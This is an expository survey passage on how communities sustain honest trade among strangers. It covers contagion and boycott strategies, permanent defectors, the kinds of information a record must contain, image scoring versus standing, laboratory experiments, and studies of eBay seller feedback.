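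Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, give a formula for the odds at each step in a community of any size. For six traders it gives these figures:

| Round | Average number of cheats | Chance that A's partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 48% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 16% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 1% |

A suffers because he soon has no honest partners left. Nobody singles him out, because nobody knows that he started the cheating. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, he earns 2 from each honest partner he can still find, which is worth 4.5 in total, compared with 10 from honest trade.

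In a large community, the punishment takes longer to reach him, but not much longer. A trader is still honest after a round only if both he and his partner were honest before it, so the honest share of the community is roughly squared in each round. In a community of 1,000, it falls from 99.9 percent to 99.8, then 99.6, and is below 2 percent after twelve rounds. In a community of a million, it takes only ten more rounds to fall that low.

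| Traders | Value of cheating at δ = 0.9 (honesty is worth 10) | Lowest δ at which contagion deters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 6.2 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.4 | 0.97 |

All rows assume g = 1. A boycott based on a complete shared record would require a δ of only 0.5, whatever the size of the community. Contagion requires a higher δ, but the required δ rises slowly as the community grows. Wolitzky states the condition as (1−δ)log N being close to zero, where N is the number of traders. The condition depends on log N because distrust spreads exponentially at first.

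### Victims who would rather not spread it

A threat deters only if people would carry it out, and B may not want to. Suppose that g and ℓ are both 0.2 in the community of six. After the first round, B knows that he and A are the only traders who have reason to cheat. If he cheats in the second round, he is 0.2 better off whoever he meets, because he gains g from an honest partner and avoids losing ℓ to A. But there is an 80 percent chance that his partner is honest, and cheating that partner would mean four cheats in the third round instead of three. Allowing for the chance that he meets A, B would lose 0.32 in later trade, which is more than he gains by cheating, so he would do better to stay honest for now and slow the contagion down.

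The problem does not arise if g and ℓ are both 1, because B then gains 1 by cheating and loses 0.54. Kandori's theorem avoids the problem by requiring ℓ to be large enough that honesty is dangerous when other players are cheating.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. Cheating becomes more attractive as more traders cheat. So if the punishment is just severe enough to stop a trader from cheating first, he will prefer to cheat once cheating has begun to spread.

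A public lottery that sometimes returns everyone to honesty can soften the punishment. If the example includes a 54 percent chance of a fresh start after each round, A is about indifferent between cheating and honesty. B still gains 0.2 by cheating in the second round but now loses only 0.11 as a result, so he spreads the distrust. Ellison also found a method that needs no lottery, in which an outbreak affects only some of the later rounds, according to a fixed calendar.

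Fresh starts also make the system less fragile. Under the original strategy, a single mistake would eventually destroy all honest trade. Ellison showed that his version stays nearly efficient if mistakes are rare, but Wolitzky points out that this result holds for a community of fixed size. If each of 1,000 traders makes one mistake in every 1,000 rounds, an outbreak starts about once a round.

Camera and Gioffré consider people who stay together for several rounds before they get a new partner, as consultants do when they move between projects. A victim can punish the cheat directly unless the cheating happens in their last round together. To deter cheating in that round, later partners punish too, but only in the last round of each partnership. Victims lose less by punishing this way, so they are more willing to do it, but the cheat also loses less, so the threat deters only people who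 are more patient.

All these results rely on the prisoner's dilemma, where punishing can be profitable. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) studies a market where punishing is not profitable. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and buyers choose between an expensive product and a cheap one without seeing the quality. A buyer wants the expensive product if the seller has chosen high quality, and the cheap one otherwise.

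Deb and González-Díaz prove that the plain contagion strategy fails in large enough communities, however patient everyone is. Suppose a seller cheats a buyer in the first round. The buyer expects her next seller to be honest, so switching to the cheap product would immediately cost her money and also spread distrust among the sellers. She therefore carries on as before instead of switching, as the strategy requires her to do.

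In their solution, buyers ignore any bad quality they receive during a long initial period. When that period ends, every buyer whom a seller has cheated switches to the cheap product. By then, a cheated buyer can believe that the cheating began long ago and that many other buyers are about to switch too, so she no longer expects to meet honest sellers. The solution works in theory, but it requires a great deal of coordination among strangers who cannot communicate.

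### In the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether people behave as Kandori's theory allows. In 28 sessions, 344 students played the prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 14 or 6, with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one. Some kept the same partner for a whole game, while others got a random partner in every round.

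The payoffs match the running example, with g and ℓ both equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.9. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion could support full honesty in groups of up to 30. The whole group saw every random draw that decided whether the game continued, so players could have used the draws as Ellison's lottery.

| Group and pairing | What players knew about a new partner | Honest in the very first round | Honest over all rounds | Honest in the second half of the session |
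|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, fixed | – | 48.2% | 54.9% | 63.4% |
| 14, random | Nothing | 42.9% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| 14, random | Average payoff in the partner's last deal | 51.8% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| 14, random | The partner's last choice | 42.9% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| 6, fixed | – | 50.0% | 50.5% | 63.4% |
| 6, random | Nothing | 55.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% |

Players in fixed pairs and players with random partners were about equally cooperative at first. Those in fixed pairs then learned to cooperate, while those with random partners learned to cheat. When Duffy and Ochs moved a cooperative group from fixed pairs to random ones, cooperation collapsed at once. It recovered just as quickly in groups that moved from random pairs to fixed ones. The players evidently understood the difference and did not count on contagion to protect them.

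Some of these players might have cooperated if more of the others had. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 players how many of the other 13 in their group would have to be honest before they would be honest themselves in a single round. Fourteen said they never would, and the median answer among the other 28 was eight. In the repeated games that followed, the fourteen were honest in 1.4 percent of rounds and the other 28 in only 6.5 percent.

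Ellison had observed that Kandori's theorem cast doubt on whether medieval trade needed institutions to publicise reputations. Duffy and Ochs take their results as evidence that such institutions were needed. That is reasonable for contagion, which failed in groups where in theory it could have worked. But players who saw their partner's last choice had a kind of shared record, and it helped them little. They were more honest than players without this information, but with only three sessions of one kind and four of the other, the difference could be chance.

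Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, had more success with strangers. They put players in groups of four, with random partners in each round and a 95 percent chance of another round. Each of their eight sessions had 20 players, who changed groups four times and never shared a group with the same person twice. Camera and Casari compared four arrangements:

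| What players knew | Extra option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own deals | None | High cooperation, rising with experience |
| Only their own deals | Pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | Significantly more cooperation |
| Everyone's past choices, without names | None | No clear benefit from the extra information |
| Everyone's past choices, with names | None | High cooperation |

The incentives to be honest were much stronger than in Duffy and Ochs's experiment. Cheating an honest partner raised a player's profit by only a third (g = 1/3). If everyone followed the contagion strategy, honesty was worth 20 and cheating 2.6, compared with 10 and 6.2 in their groups of 14. Since Duffy and Ochs found no significant difference between groups of 14 and 6, the smaller gain from cheating and the longer games may have mattered more than group size.

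Camera and Casari's players did not follow the contagion strategy closely, however, and avoided punishing indiscriminately. When they could recognise people, they tended to cheat those who had cheated them and to ignore what a partner had done to others. This bilateral punishment works well when any two people meet in one round out of three, but it is little help in larger communities, where any two people meet less often.

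### A few permanent cheats

The theories above assume that every trader weighs the consequences of cheating. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky studied what happens when each trader has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, who cheats in every round regardless of the consequences. According to Wolitzky's survey, the average trader in a large enough anonymous community then earns almost no more than he would if everyone always cheated. This holds in every equilibrium, including Ellison's, however patient the traders are.

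The proof compares a calculating trader with a permanent defector. Suppose there are 1,000 traders and each has a 1 percent chance of being a permanent defector. The chance of exactly ten permanent defectors is 12.6 percent, and the chance of exactly eleven is 11.4 percent. If a calculating trader starts to cheat in every round, the others see what they would have seen with one more permanent defector. One more was almost as likely to begin with, so his cheating hardly changes how he can expect the others to behave.

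By always cheating, he therefore gains at least the smaller of g and ℓ in every round where he would have been honest, and loses almost nothing later. If honesty were common in equilibrium, he would do better by always cheating, so calculating traders must also cheat almost all the time.

Small groups are more likely to have no permanent defectors. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being one, a group of 14 has none 87 percent of the time. But a third of Duffy and Ochs's 42 players said they would not cooperate in a game of a single round. If the same share of people never cooperate at all, a group of 14 will contain four or five of them on average.

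Most real traders can recognise the people they deal with, and then the result is less bleak. Each trader can simply refuse to be honest with anyone who has cheated him personally. Since he meets a given partner once in every N−1 rounds on average, this deters a calculating partner when

δ/((1−δ)(N−1)) ≥ g.

With g = 1, it works for up to 100 traders if δ is 0.99 and up to 1,000 if δ is 0.999. (This leaves out the small risk that a new partner is a permanent defector.)

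Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that larger communities cannot sustain cooperation by combining names with multilateral punishment if traders have no other information. When (1−δ)N is large, cooperation again collapses in every equilibrium. This quantity is the ratio of the typical wait before two traders meet again, about N rounds, to the number of future rounds that matter to them, about 1/(1−δ). For a million traders, contagion seemed to need a δ of only 0.97, but with permanent defectors present, δ has to be close to 0.999999.

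### Counting the information

Wolitzky explains the collapse by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Since punishing everyone together does not work, traders have to hold each person responsible for his own conduct. Monitoring N people reasonably accurately takes a number of bits proportional to N, but a trader learns only one bit per round: whether his current partner cheated him. He therefore needs on the order of N rounds to find out about everyone, and if (1−δ)N is large, a punishment delayed that long does not deter cheating.

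A fixed amount of extra news does not help either. Suppose that after each round the whole community learns what K randomly chosen traders have just done, and permanently boycotts any who cheated. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, catching one cheat in nine is enough to deter cheating, as in the first section, so the announcements must cover about 111 traders out of 1,000, or about 111,000 out of a million. If K stays the same as the community grows, each trader's risk of exposure shrinks towards zero.

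Sugaya and Wolitzky show that gossip restores cooperation if, before each deal, the two partners tell each other what they think of every other member of the community. Each conversation then carries nearly N bits, so the flow of information grows with the number of people to watch. Cooperation again requires only that (1−δ)log N be close to zero. News of a cheat spreads about as fast as distrust did under contagion, but it includes his name, so honest traders can keep dealing with each other.

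The theorem says only that gossip can support an honest equilibrium, and it does not require anyone to be able to verify what others say. The Maghribis' letters carried news of this kind. (Researchers have also studied gossip among AI agents, which a later section describes.)

Gossip is also wasteful, because a trader hears about everyone when he needs information only about the person he will meet in the next round. A record he can consult by name gives him that information. Sugaya and Wolitzky's collapse theorem does not cover such records, because it assumes that any extra news a trader receives is unrelated to whom he will meet next. Wolitzky notes that seeing only the next partner's latest act can sometimes support cooperation, even in an infinite population.

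Whether a community needs records depends on its size and how often its members meet. Two people who deal with each other often can do without a record, and perhaps so can a small group whose members are only modestly tempted to cheat. A large community whose members seldom meet again needs either gossip or a record that covers everyone, because it will almost certainly contain some people whom no threat can deter. A record can hold far less information than the gossip it replaces, but it has to be the right information. When Duffy and Ochs let players see their partner's last choice, the players still cheated more than four times out of five.

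## Theory since 1992: what a record must contain

A record that shows only what each trader did can be ambiguous. Suppose A cheats B, and C then punishes A by cheating him. Both A and C now have an entry for cheating, and C's next partner cannot tell which entry was an offence and which was a punishment. If she punishes C, traders will stop punishing people like A, but if she excuses C, she has to excuse A as well.

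Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, classify records by the information that goes into each new entry:

| Kind of record | What a new entry depends on |
|---|---|
| First-order record | What the trader did |
| Second-order record | What the trader did and what his partner did |
| Label | What both of them did and what the partner's own record was |

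They count eBay's feedback as a first-order record, because buyers learn nothing about how a seller's past customers behaved. Airbnb's feedback is closer to a second-order record, because users can also read what a person wrote about his own past partners.

### Labels and second-order records

In the 1992 paper that introduced contagion, Kandori also proved that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and a fixed rule determines how the label changes. In *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (2007), Dal Bó proved a similar result for patient people who meet at random and have only simple local information.

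Clark and colleagues show that a second-order record can do the same job. In a simple version of their rule, everyone starts with a good record, and a trader's record turns bad for ever if he cheats an honest partner. Two traders with good records deal honestly. If either has a bad record, both cheat. (Clark and colleagues' own rule also gives the victim a bad record, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this.)

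For g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the table compares the current and future payoffs a trader can expect in every case from following the rule and from breaking it once.

| Trader's record | Partner's record | The rule | Value of following it | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Be honest | 10 | 2 |
| Good | Bad | Cheat | 9 | 8 |
| Bad | Good | Cheat | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | Bad | Cheat | 0 | −1 |

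Cheating is tempting only when both traders have good records, and the condition for resisting it is the same as in the boycott, δ ≥ g/(1+g). In the second row, the trader with a good record punishes the one with a bad record and keeps her good record, because the entry shows that he cheated her too. She doesn't need to prove that his record was bad, because a trader with a good record would have been honest with her.

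Honest traders sometimes get a bad record by mistake, so Clark and colleagues also study a version where a bad record turns good again after a fixed number of deals in which both sides cheated. When mistakes are rare enough and careers long enough, almost all deals are honest for any values of g and ℓ.

This works only if the offender cheats while others are punishing him. Adjusted tit-for-tat requires him to be honest and accept his loss. A second-order record would then show his punisher cheating an honest partner, which looks like a new offence, so adjusted tit-for-tat needs labels.

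The same difficulty arises if an offender can act first, for example by paying in advance. His partner can then no longer punish him without spoiling her own record, so she deals honestly and he earns 1 instead of 0. His bad record therefore does not hurt him. Clark and colleagues find that cooperation fails here with first- or second-order records, but labels can still support it.

### Why first-order records fail when g exceeds ℓ

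With a first-order record, an entry for cheating has the same effect whoever the partner was. Let m be the amount by which such an entry reduces a trader's later earnings, in today's terms. He will be honest with an honest partner only if m is at least g, the gain from cheating. He will punish a cheating partner only if m is at most ℓ, the loss he would suffer by being honest. So the record must satisfy

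g ≤ m ≤ ℓ,

which is impossible if g is greater than ℓ. A penalty large enough to protect honest partners is then also large enough to make people deal honestly with cheats.

The table tests this with numbers on each side of g = ℓ. Payoffs include the cost of the entry, m.

| g | ℓ | m | Honest partner: be honest or cheat | Cheating partner: be honest or cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
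| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 or 0 | −3 or −2 | Treat each partner as he deserves |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 or 2 | −1.5 or −1 | Cheat everyone |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 or 1.25 | −1.5 or −1.75 | Cheat the honest, be honest with cheats |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 or 0.5 | −1.5 or −2.5 | Be honest with everyone |

The third row cannot describe an equilibrium of the kind that Clark and colleagues study. Two traders with the same record treat each other alike, but in that row each would want to do the opposite of the other. This leaves traders who cheat everyone and traders who are honest with everyone. Neither kind looks at a partner's record, so a bad record costs nothing and m falls to zero. Everyone then cheats. Clark and colleagues prove that this is the only strict equilibrium whenever g is at least ℓ. (In a strict equilibrium, anyone who departs from the rule is worse off, not merely no better off.)

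Satoru Takahashi found cooperative equilibria that are not strict. They adjust each trader's later earnings so that he does equally well whether he is honest or cheats, and he is therefore willing to do whatever his partner's record requires. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows that these equilibria fail if a few people follow fixed habits instead of calculating.

In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, g and ℓ were both 1, so players who saw their partner's last choice were in a game where a first-order record gives no strict reason to cooperate. This may help explain why the information had so little effect, although the theory assumes a much larger population than the experiment's groups of 14.

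### When one mistake leads to more

Takahashi found an equilibrium in which a first-order record supports honest trade whenever g is less than ℓ, provided that records never contain mistakes. But Wolitzky notes that even rare mistakes would eventually destroy all honest trade in that equilibrium.

*Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, an earlier working paper by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), explains how the damage spreads. A cheat loses 1 each time another trader turns one of his later honest deals into a deal where both sides cheat, so making him lose g takes about g such deals. Each of those deals also puts an entry for cheating on the punisher's record, and other traders then punish him too. If g is 0.5, one mistaken entry leads to 0.5 more on average, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two entries including the first. If g is 2, it leads to two more, then four,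 then eight.

One remedy is to tolerate a few entries before punishing anyone. This limits the damage only if g is less than ℓ/(1+ℓ), and even then the share of behaviour that is honest is at most ℓ/(1+ℓ). With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, that maximum is 75 percent.

Clark and colleagues get much better results by adding traders who cooperate with everyone, whom they call supercooperators. For example, a community might use these rules:

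| Entries for cheating | What the trader does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Is honest with anyone who has fewer than 5 entries, and cheats the rest |
| 3 or 4 | Is honest with everyone, including known cheats |
| 5 or more | Cheats everyone |

A trader with four entries would rather lose ℓ to a known cheat than get a fifth entry, after which most people would cheat him. A trader with no entries has less reason to accept that loss, because he may retire before he reaches five. When traders with three or four entries stop punishing, they also stop getting entries. Fewer people then reach five, so others have fewer cheats to punish.

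The 2021 paper gives exact conditions for nearly complete honesty when mistakes are rare and careers long. It considers only strict equilibria in which partners never both cheat if they could agree on something better for both. In these equilibria, a first-order record supports such honesty only if g is less than ℓ and either g is less than 1 or ℓ is greater than g + g². Otherwise everyone always cheats.

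| g | ℓ | Second-order record | First-order record, no mistakes | First-order record, rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Works | Works | Works |
| 1 | 3 | Works | Works | Works, with supercooperators |
| 2 | 3 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 2 | 1.5 | Works | Fails | Fails |

### Refusing to deal

The Maghribis and the merchants at the fairs avoided the problem more simply, by refusing to trade. A refusal does not look like cheating, so even a first-order record is enough to distinguish an offender from someone who punished him.

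Suppose either side can refuse a deal, in which case both get x, which is between 0 and 1. A trader's record turns bad only if he cheats, and everyone refuses to deal with people who have bad records. No trader gains by refusing an honest partner, since he would get x instead of 1, so nobody has to ask whether a refusal was justified. A cheat gains g once and then loses 1−x in every later deal. Honesty is at least as good when

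δ(1−x)/(1−δ) ≥ g.

The condition no longer depends on the victim's loss, ℓ. In the example with g = 2 and ℓ = 1.5, where a first-order record failed, enforcement now works if δ is at least 0.67 when x = 0, or at least 0.8 when x = 0.5.

Clark and colleagues call this an unprofitable punishment and relate it to a debate about how human cooperation evolved. Robert Boyd, Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and others argued that people must have social preferences, such as a willingness to punish at their own expense, partly because it is hard to tell a deserved punishment from an offence. Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala replied that people mostly just avoid those who behave badly. The theory partly supports both sides, because this ambiguity is a serious obstacle when people can punish only by cheating but disappears when they can walk away.

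It is also less of a problem when only one side can cheat. If a seller chooses the quality and the buyer only decides what to buy, a first-order record of the seller's conduct is always enough, according to Clark and colleagues.

### Which observations help most

Traders often hear about only a few of a partner's past deals. Heller and Mohlin study a large population of patient traders who each see a random sample of at least two, and they assume that a few people follow fixed habits. They ask when full cooperation can last, depending on what the sample shows:

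| What a trader learns about each past deal | When cooperation can last | g = 0.6, ℓ = 0.4 | g = 2, ℓ = 2.5 | g = 2, ℓ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner did | g < ℓ | No | Yes | No |
| Only whether both were honest | g < (1+ℓ)/2 | Yes | No | No |
| What both of them did | g < (1+ℓ)/2 | Yes | No | No |
| What the partner did, but only if the other side was honest | Always | Yes | Yes | Yes |

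With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, traders do worse if they see more. In the first case, traders learn only whether there was a conflict. A cheat gains 2, and he loses 1+ℓ, or 3.5, each time a later partner cheats him while he is honest. To deter cheating, each conflict must therefore lead to at least 2/3.5, or 0.57, further conflicts for the cheat on average. But observers can't tell the cheat from his victim, so they distrust both. Counting both traders, one conflict leads to at least 1.14 more, and distrust grows until almost everyone cheats.

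Letting traders see what both sides did doesn't help. Someone who cheated an honest partner was then probably an ordinary trader who had seen something bad in that partner's past, and only occasionally a habitual cheat, so the offence is weaker evidence of future cheating than it should be. Traders become more suspicious of people who cheated a cheat, and so they punish the people the record was supposed to protect. This is consistent with Clark and colleagues' result for second-order records, because the traders in their model see the whole record and know who is in good standing.

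The last kind of information works in every prisoner's dilemma because it does not record the cheating of a cheat. The law merchant's list had the same advantage. Only an honest plaintiff could win damages, so nobody could get a bad mark for punishing a cheat who cheated back.

Such a judge has to find out what both sides did. Clark and colleagues point out that a trader has no reason to lie about her partner's conduct if her report cannot affect her own record. But she has a reason to lie about whether she cheated first. They leave open how a community could get honest reports about context.

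Traders may also record deals that never took place. In the 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues find that a count of honest deals alone cannot support cooperation. Counting instances of cheating can support it for some values of g and ℓ, because nobody wants to forge entries against himself, but this fails if traders can keep their cheating off the record.

### Image scoring and standing

Biologists had a similar argument about why people help strangers who will never repay them. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that such help can evolve if everyone has an image score. A person's score rises by one point for each time they help and falls by one for each time they refuse, and people help only those with positive scores.

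An image score is a first-order record. In the biologists' usual model g equals ℓ, the borderline case in which a first-order record fails. A donor who refuses someone with a bad score damages his own score as much as if he had refused someone with a good one. He should therefore help everyone if his score is worth more to him than the cost of helping, and nobody if it is worth less. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that cooperation in models of this kind cycles, although people in experiments reward those who have been generous to others.

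The alternative, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, is standing. A person loses good standing by refusing to help someone who deserves it, but not by refusing someone who has lost his own standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that a stricter rule did well in their simulations of evolution. It also condemns people who help the undeserving:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern-judging |
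|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | Better | Good | Good |
| Refused a good person | Worse | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad person | Better | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad person | Worse | No change | Good |

Olof Leimar, Peter Hammerstein and others stressed that the choice between these rules matters mainly when people make mistakes. If nobody ever refused to help by accident, a community of helpers would have no bad members to judge.

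Standing depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that earlier models assumed a central authority that told everyone the same thing. If people judge for themselves, two observers may disagree about B. When A refuses to help B, one observer sees a deserved punishment and the other sees an offence, so they disagree about A too. Simulations suggest that such disagreements can undermine even the most successful rules.

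Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, agree that image scoring gives people too weak an incentive and that standing requires too much information. They propose simple first-order records with some tolerance for bad entries. These can robustly support cooperation only where cheating is more tempting against a cheat than against an honest partner, as when ℓ exceeds g.

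*The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) tested whether people use second-order information when they have it. The experiment put 168 participants into groups of 12 for 11 rounds, with a new partner each round. Helping gave the partner 25 points and took 5 from the helper in half of the groups and 10 in the others. From the third round on, participants saw whether their partner had helped in the last round, and whether the person their partner faced in that round had helped in the round before. Twice, participants had to say whether they would help for each of the four possible combinations.

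There are 16 ways to answer, and the theory predicted that people would use four of them:

| Whom the participant refuses to help | Uses second-order information? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| Anyone who refused last time | No |
| Only those who refused someone who had helped | Yes |
| Only those who refused someone who had refused | Yes |

(The last strategy looks perverse, but habitual refusers often have that history too, so it still punishes some of them.)

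More than 75 percent of participants used one of these four strategies, compared with the 25 percent that random answers would produce. This figure does not show how many used the extra information, because two of the four strategies ignore it. The comparison between the two costs of helping is better evidence. The theory predicted that when helping cost more, fewer people would follow the strategy of refusing only those who had turned away a helper, and Gaudeul and colleagues report that the mix of strategies changed as predicted. So some participants probably excused a justified refusal, but fewer did so when helping cost more.

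## Online feedback since 1995: does it discipline sellers?

On eBay, an auction site that opened in 1995, buyers paid strangers and then waited for a parcel. A seller could keep the money and send nothing, or send something worse than promised. Buyers couldn't cheat in the same way, because a seller who wasn't paid still had the goods. In theory, a first-order record is enough when only one side can cheat, so eBay could keep its record simple. It was less clear why buyers would bother to leave feedback, or why a seller with a bad record wouldn't open a new account.

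### eBay's first design

A new user gave eBay his name and contact details and chose a pseudonym, which other users saw instead of his name. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser 2002) explains that eBay originally checked only that his email address worked. Anyone could get another address for free, register again and leave his old record behind.

After a sale on eBay, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of comment. eBay displayed a score next to the seller's pseudonym, which was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively. A buyer who wanted to read the complaints had to click on this score and scroll through all the praise, because eBay offered no way to search for them. At first, users could even rate people they had never dealt with. eBay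 stopped accepting negative ratings of this kind in February 1999 and the rest a year later.

In theory, this system was unlikely to work. Bilateral punishment could do little, because most buyers never dealt with the same seller again. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 sellers through 168,680 sales in five months of 1999 and found that 89 percent of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. A selfish buyer would not bother to leave a rating, since it mainly helps later buyers. And if buyers did report a cheat, he could come back under a new name.

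### Few complaints, but useful ones

Resnick and Zeckhauser also examined 36,233 sales of items that sellers had listed on a single day in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in just over half of them, and 99.1 percent of these ratings were positive. Resnick and Zeckhauser put this down to courtesy. People rate a seller much as they would say thank you, and both courtesy and fear of retaliation make them reluctant to complain.

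The few complaints still helped to predict trouble. Resnick and Zeckhauser used each seller's record to estimate the chance that his next buyer would leave a neutral or negative rating:

| Seller's record | Chance of a neutral or negative rating |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 1.91% |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 0.53% |
| 100 positive, none negative | 0.18% |

eBay's scores for the last two sellers would be 97 and 100, so the score hid a threefold difference in risk. A buyer who used the full record, and was willing to pass up half of the good deals, could have avoided more than four-fifths of the bad ones.

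Buyers could use feedback records to screen sellers, but this does not prove that the records made sellers more honest. Experienced sellers received fewer complaints, perhaps because they had learned the trade. Worse sellers may also have left or changed their names, and buyers may have hesitated to criticise a seller whom hundreds of others had praised.

Sellers seemed to care about their ratings. Of 1,580 negative ratings that Resnick and Zeckhauser sampled from 1 May 1999, 29 percent drew a written reply from the recipient. Sellers who care have some reason to behave well, though replying takes much less effort than providing good service.

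Feedback may deter sellers from cheating even if buyers rarely complain. Resnick and Zeckhauser suppose, for the sake of argument, that one sale in ten disappoints the buyer. Only 0.3 percent of sales led to a negative rating, so a disappointed buyer would leave one about 3 percent of the time. In the boycott model with g = 1 and δ = 0.9, a seller is deterred only if cheating carries at least an 11 percent chance of a bad mark. But the typical seller in the sample sold 76 items in five months, or about one every two days, so his next sale was worth almost as much as the present one. At δ = 0.99, a 1 percent chance is enough to deter him. This calculation assumes that one bad mark drives away every later buyer, which may not happen in practice.

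### What buyers paid for an established name

By the mid-2000s, some fifteen studies had tested whether buyers paid more to sellers with better ratings. Most found that they did, but the results varied widely. One study of collectible coins found that a third negative rating cut the price by 11 percent, while a study of golf clubs found no clear effect of negative ratings. Experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so a simple comparison can attribute to ratings a price difference that is due to skill.

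Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who dealt in vintage postcards, had a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established identity and the other under one of seven new ones. Both lots had the same starting price and the same kind of description, but he listed them in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the experiment.

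| Result for 198 usable pairs | Established identity | New identities |
|---|---|---|
| Lots sold | 63% | 56% |
| Pairs in which this side did better | 81 | 58 |

(In the other 59 pairs neither lot sold, or both sold at the same price.)

Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more for a lot from the established identity, or about $1.20 at the median price of $14.99, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight discount to a premium of about 18 percent. Part of the premium may come from Swanson's old customers, who knew him from experience and did not need the public record. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated him before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on his established lots and 11 percent on the other lots.

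A second experiment tested whether complaints hurt a new seller. Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings for each. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs of lots, one in each pair under a name with complaints and the other under a new name without any. Sixteen lots sold under the names without complaints and 14 under the names with them, and prices did not clearly differ either.

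With so few lots, the study could have missed a real effect. Buyers may also have distrusted these complaints, which came from users with no ratings of their own. Resnick and colleagues think it more likely that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which one complaint barely changed. They cite evidence that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

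These experiments measure only buyers' response, because Swanson gave the same service under every name. Whether the premium would keep a less scrupulous seller honest depends on how he cheats. A seller who takes a buyer's $15, keeps the goods and resells them for $15 has gained $15. If he then has to start under a new name and earns $1.20 less on each sale, 13 sales wipe out that gain. The new identities had collected as many as 17 positive ratings by the end of the first experiment without catching up, so the premium might well deter this kind of theft. It would do much less to deter a seller who cheats one buyer in fifty and keeps his old name because nobody reads the complaints.

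### Sales after the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to complaints. A seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. After four weeks of that decline, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would have 72, compared with 122 if the growth had continued.

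These complaints did not arrive at random, however. A seller is more likely to receive his first complaint when he is unusually busy or when something has gone wrong with his business, and in either case his sales might have fallen even if no buyer had read the complaint.

Later complaints arrived 25 percent faster than the first but had much less effect. One possible explanation for the faster pace is that sellers try less hard once they have lost a clean record, like the marked trader in the boycott model who has nothing left to protect. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that buyers become more willing to complain about a seller who already has a complaint, which they call stoning. The seller's service may also have worsened before the first complaint, which would explain both that complaint and the later ones.

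Cabral and Hortacsu also found selection, since sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their career average. Theory predicts this, because a seller who expects few future sales values his reputation less, but a run of bad luck could also make an honest seller give up. An earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), adds that some sellers who left might return under a new identity, and that better sellers might first collect good ratings as buyers before they start selling.

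### Strangers and partners in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can separate sellers' conduct from selection, because the experimenter decides who trades under which conditions. In *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) compared a market of strangers without feedback, one of strangers with feedback, and one in which the same people traded with each other repeatedly. The buyer decided whether to send money, and the seller then decided whether to ship.

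In the experiment, feedback made trade among strangers substantially more efficient. According to Resnick and colleagues, buyers trusted more and sellers shipped more often than without feedback, but both did so less than in the market with fixed partners. The feedback told people how others had behaved, so the experiment shows what a reliable record can do, whereas eBay had to depend on what buyers chose to report.

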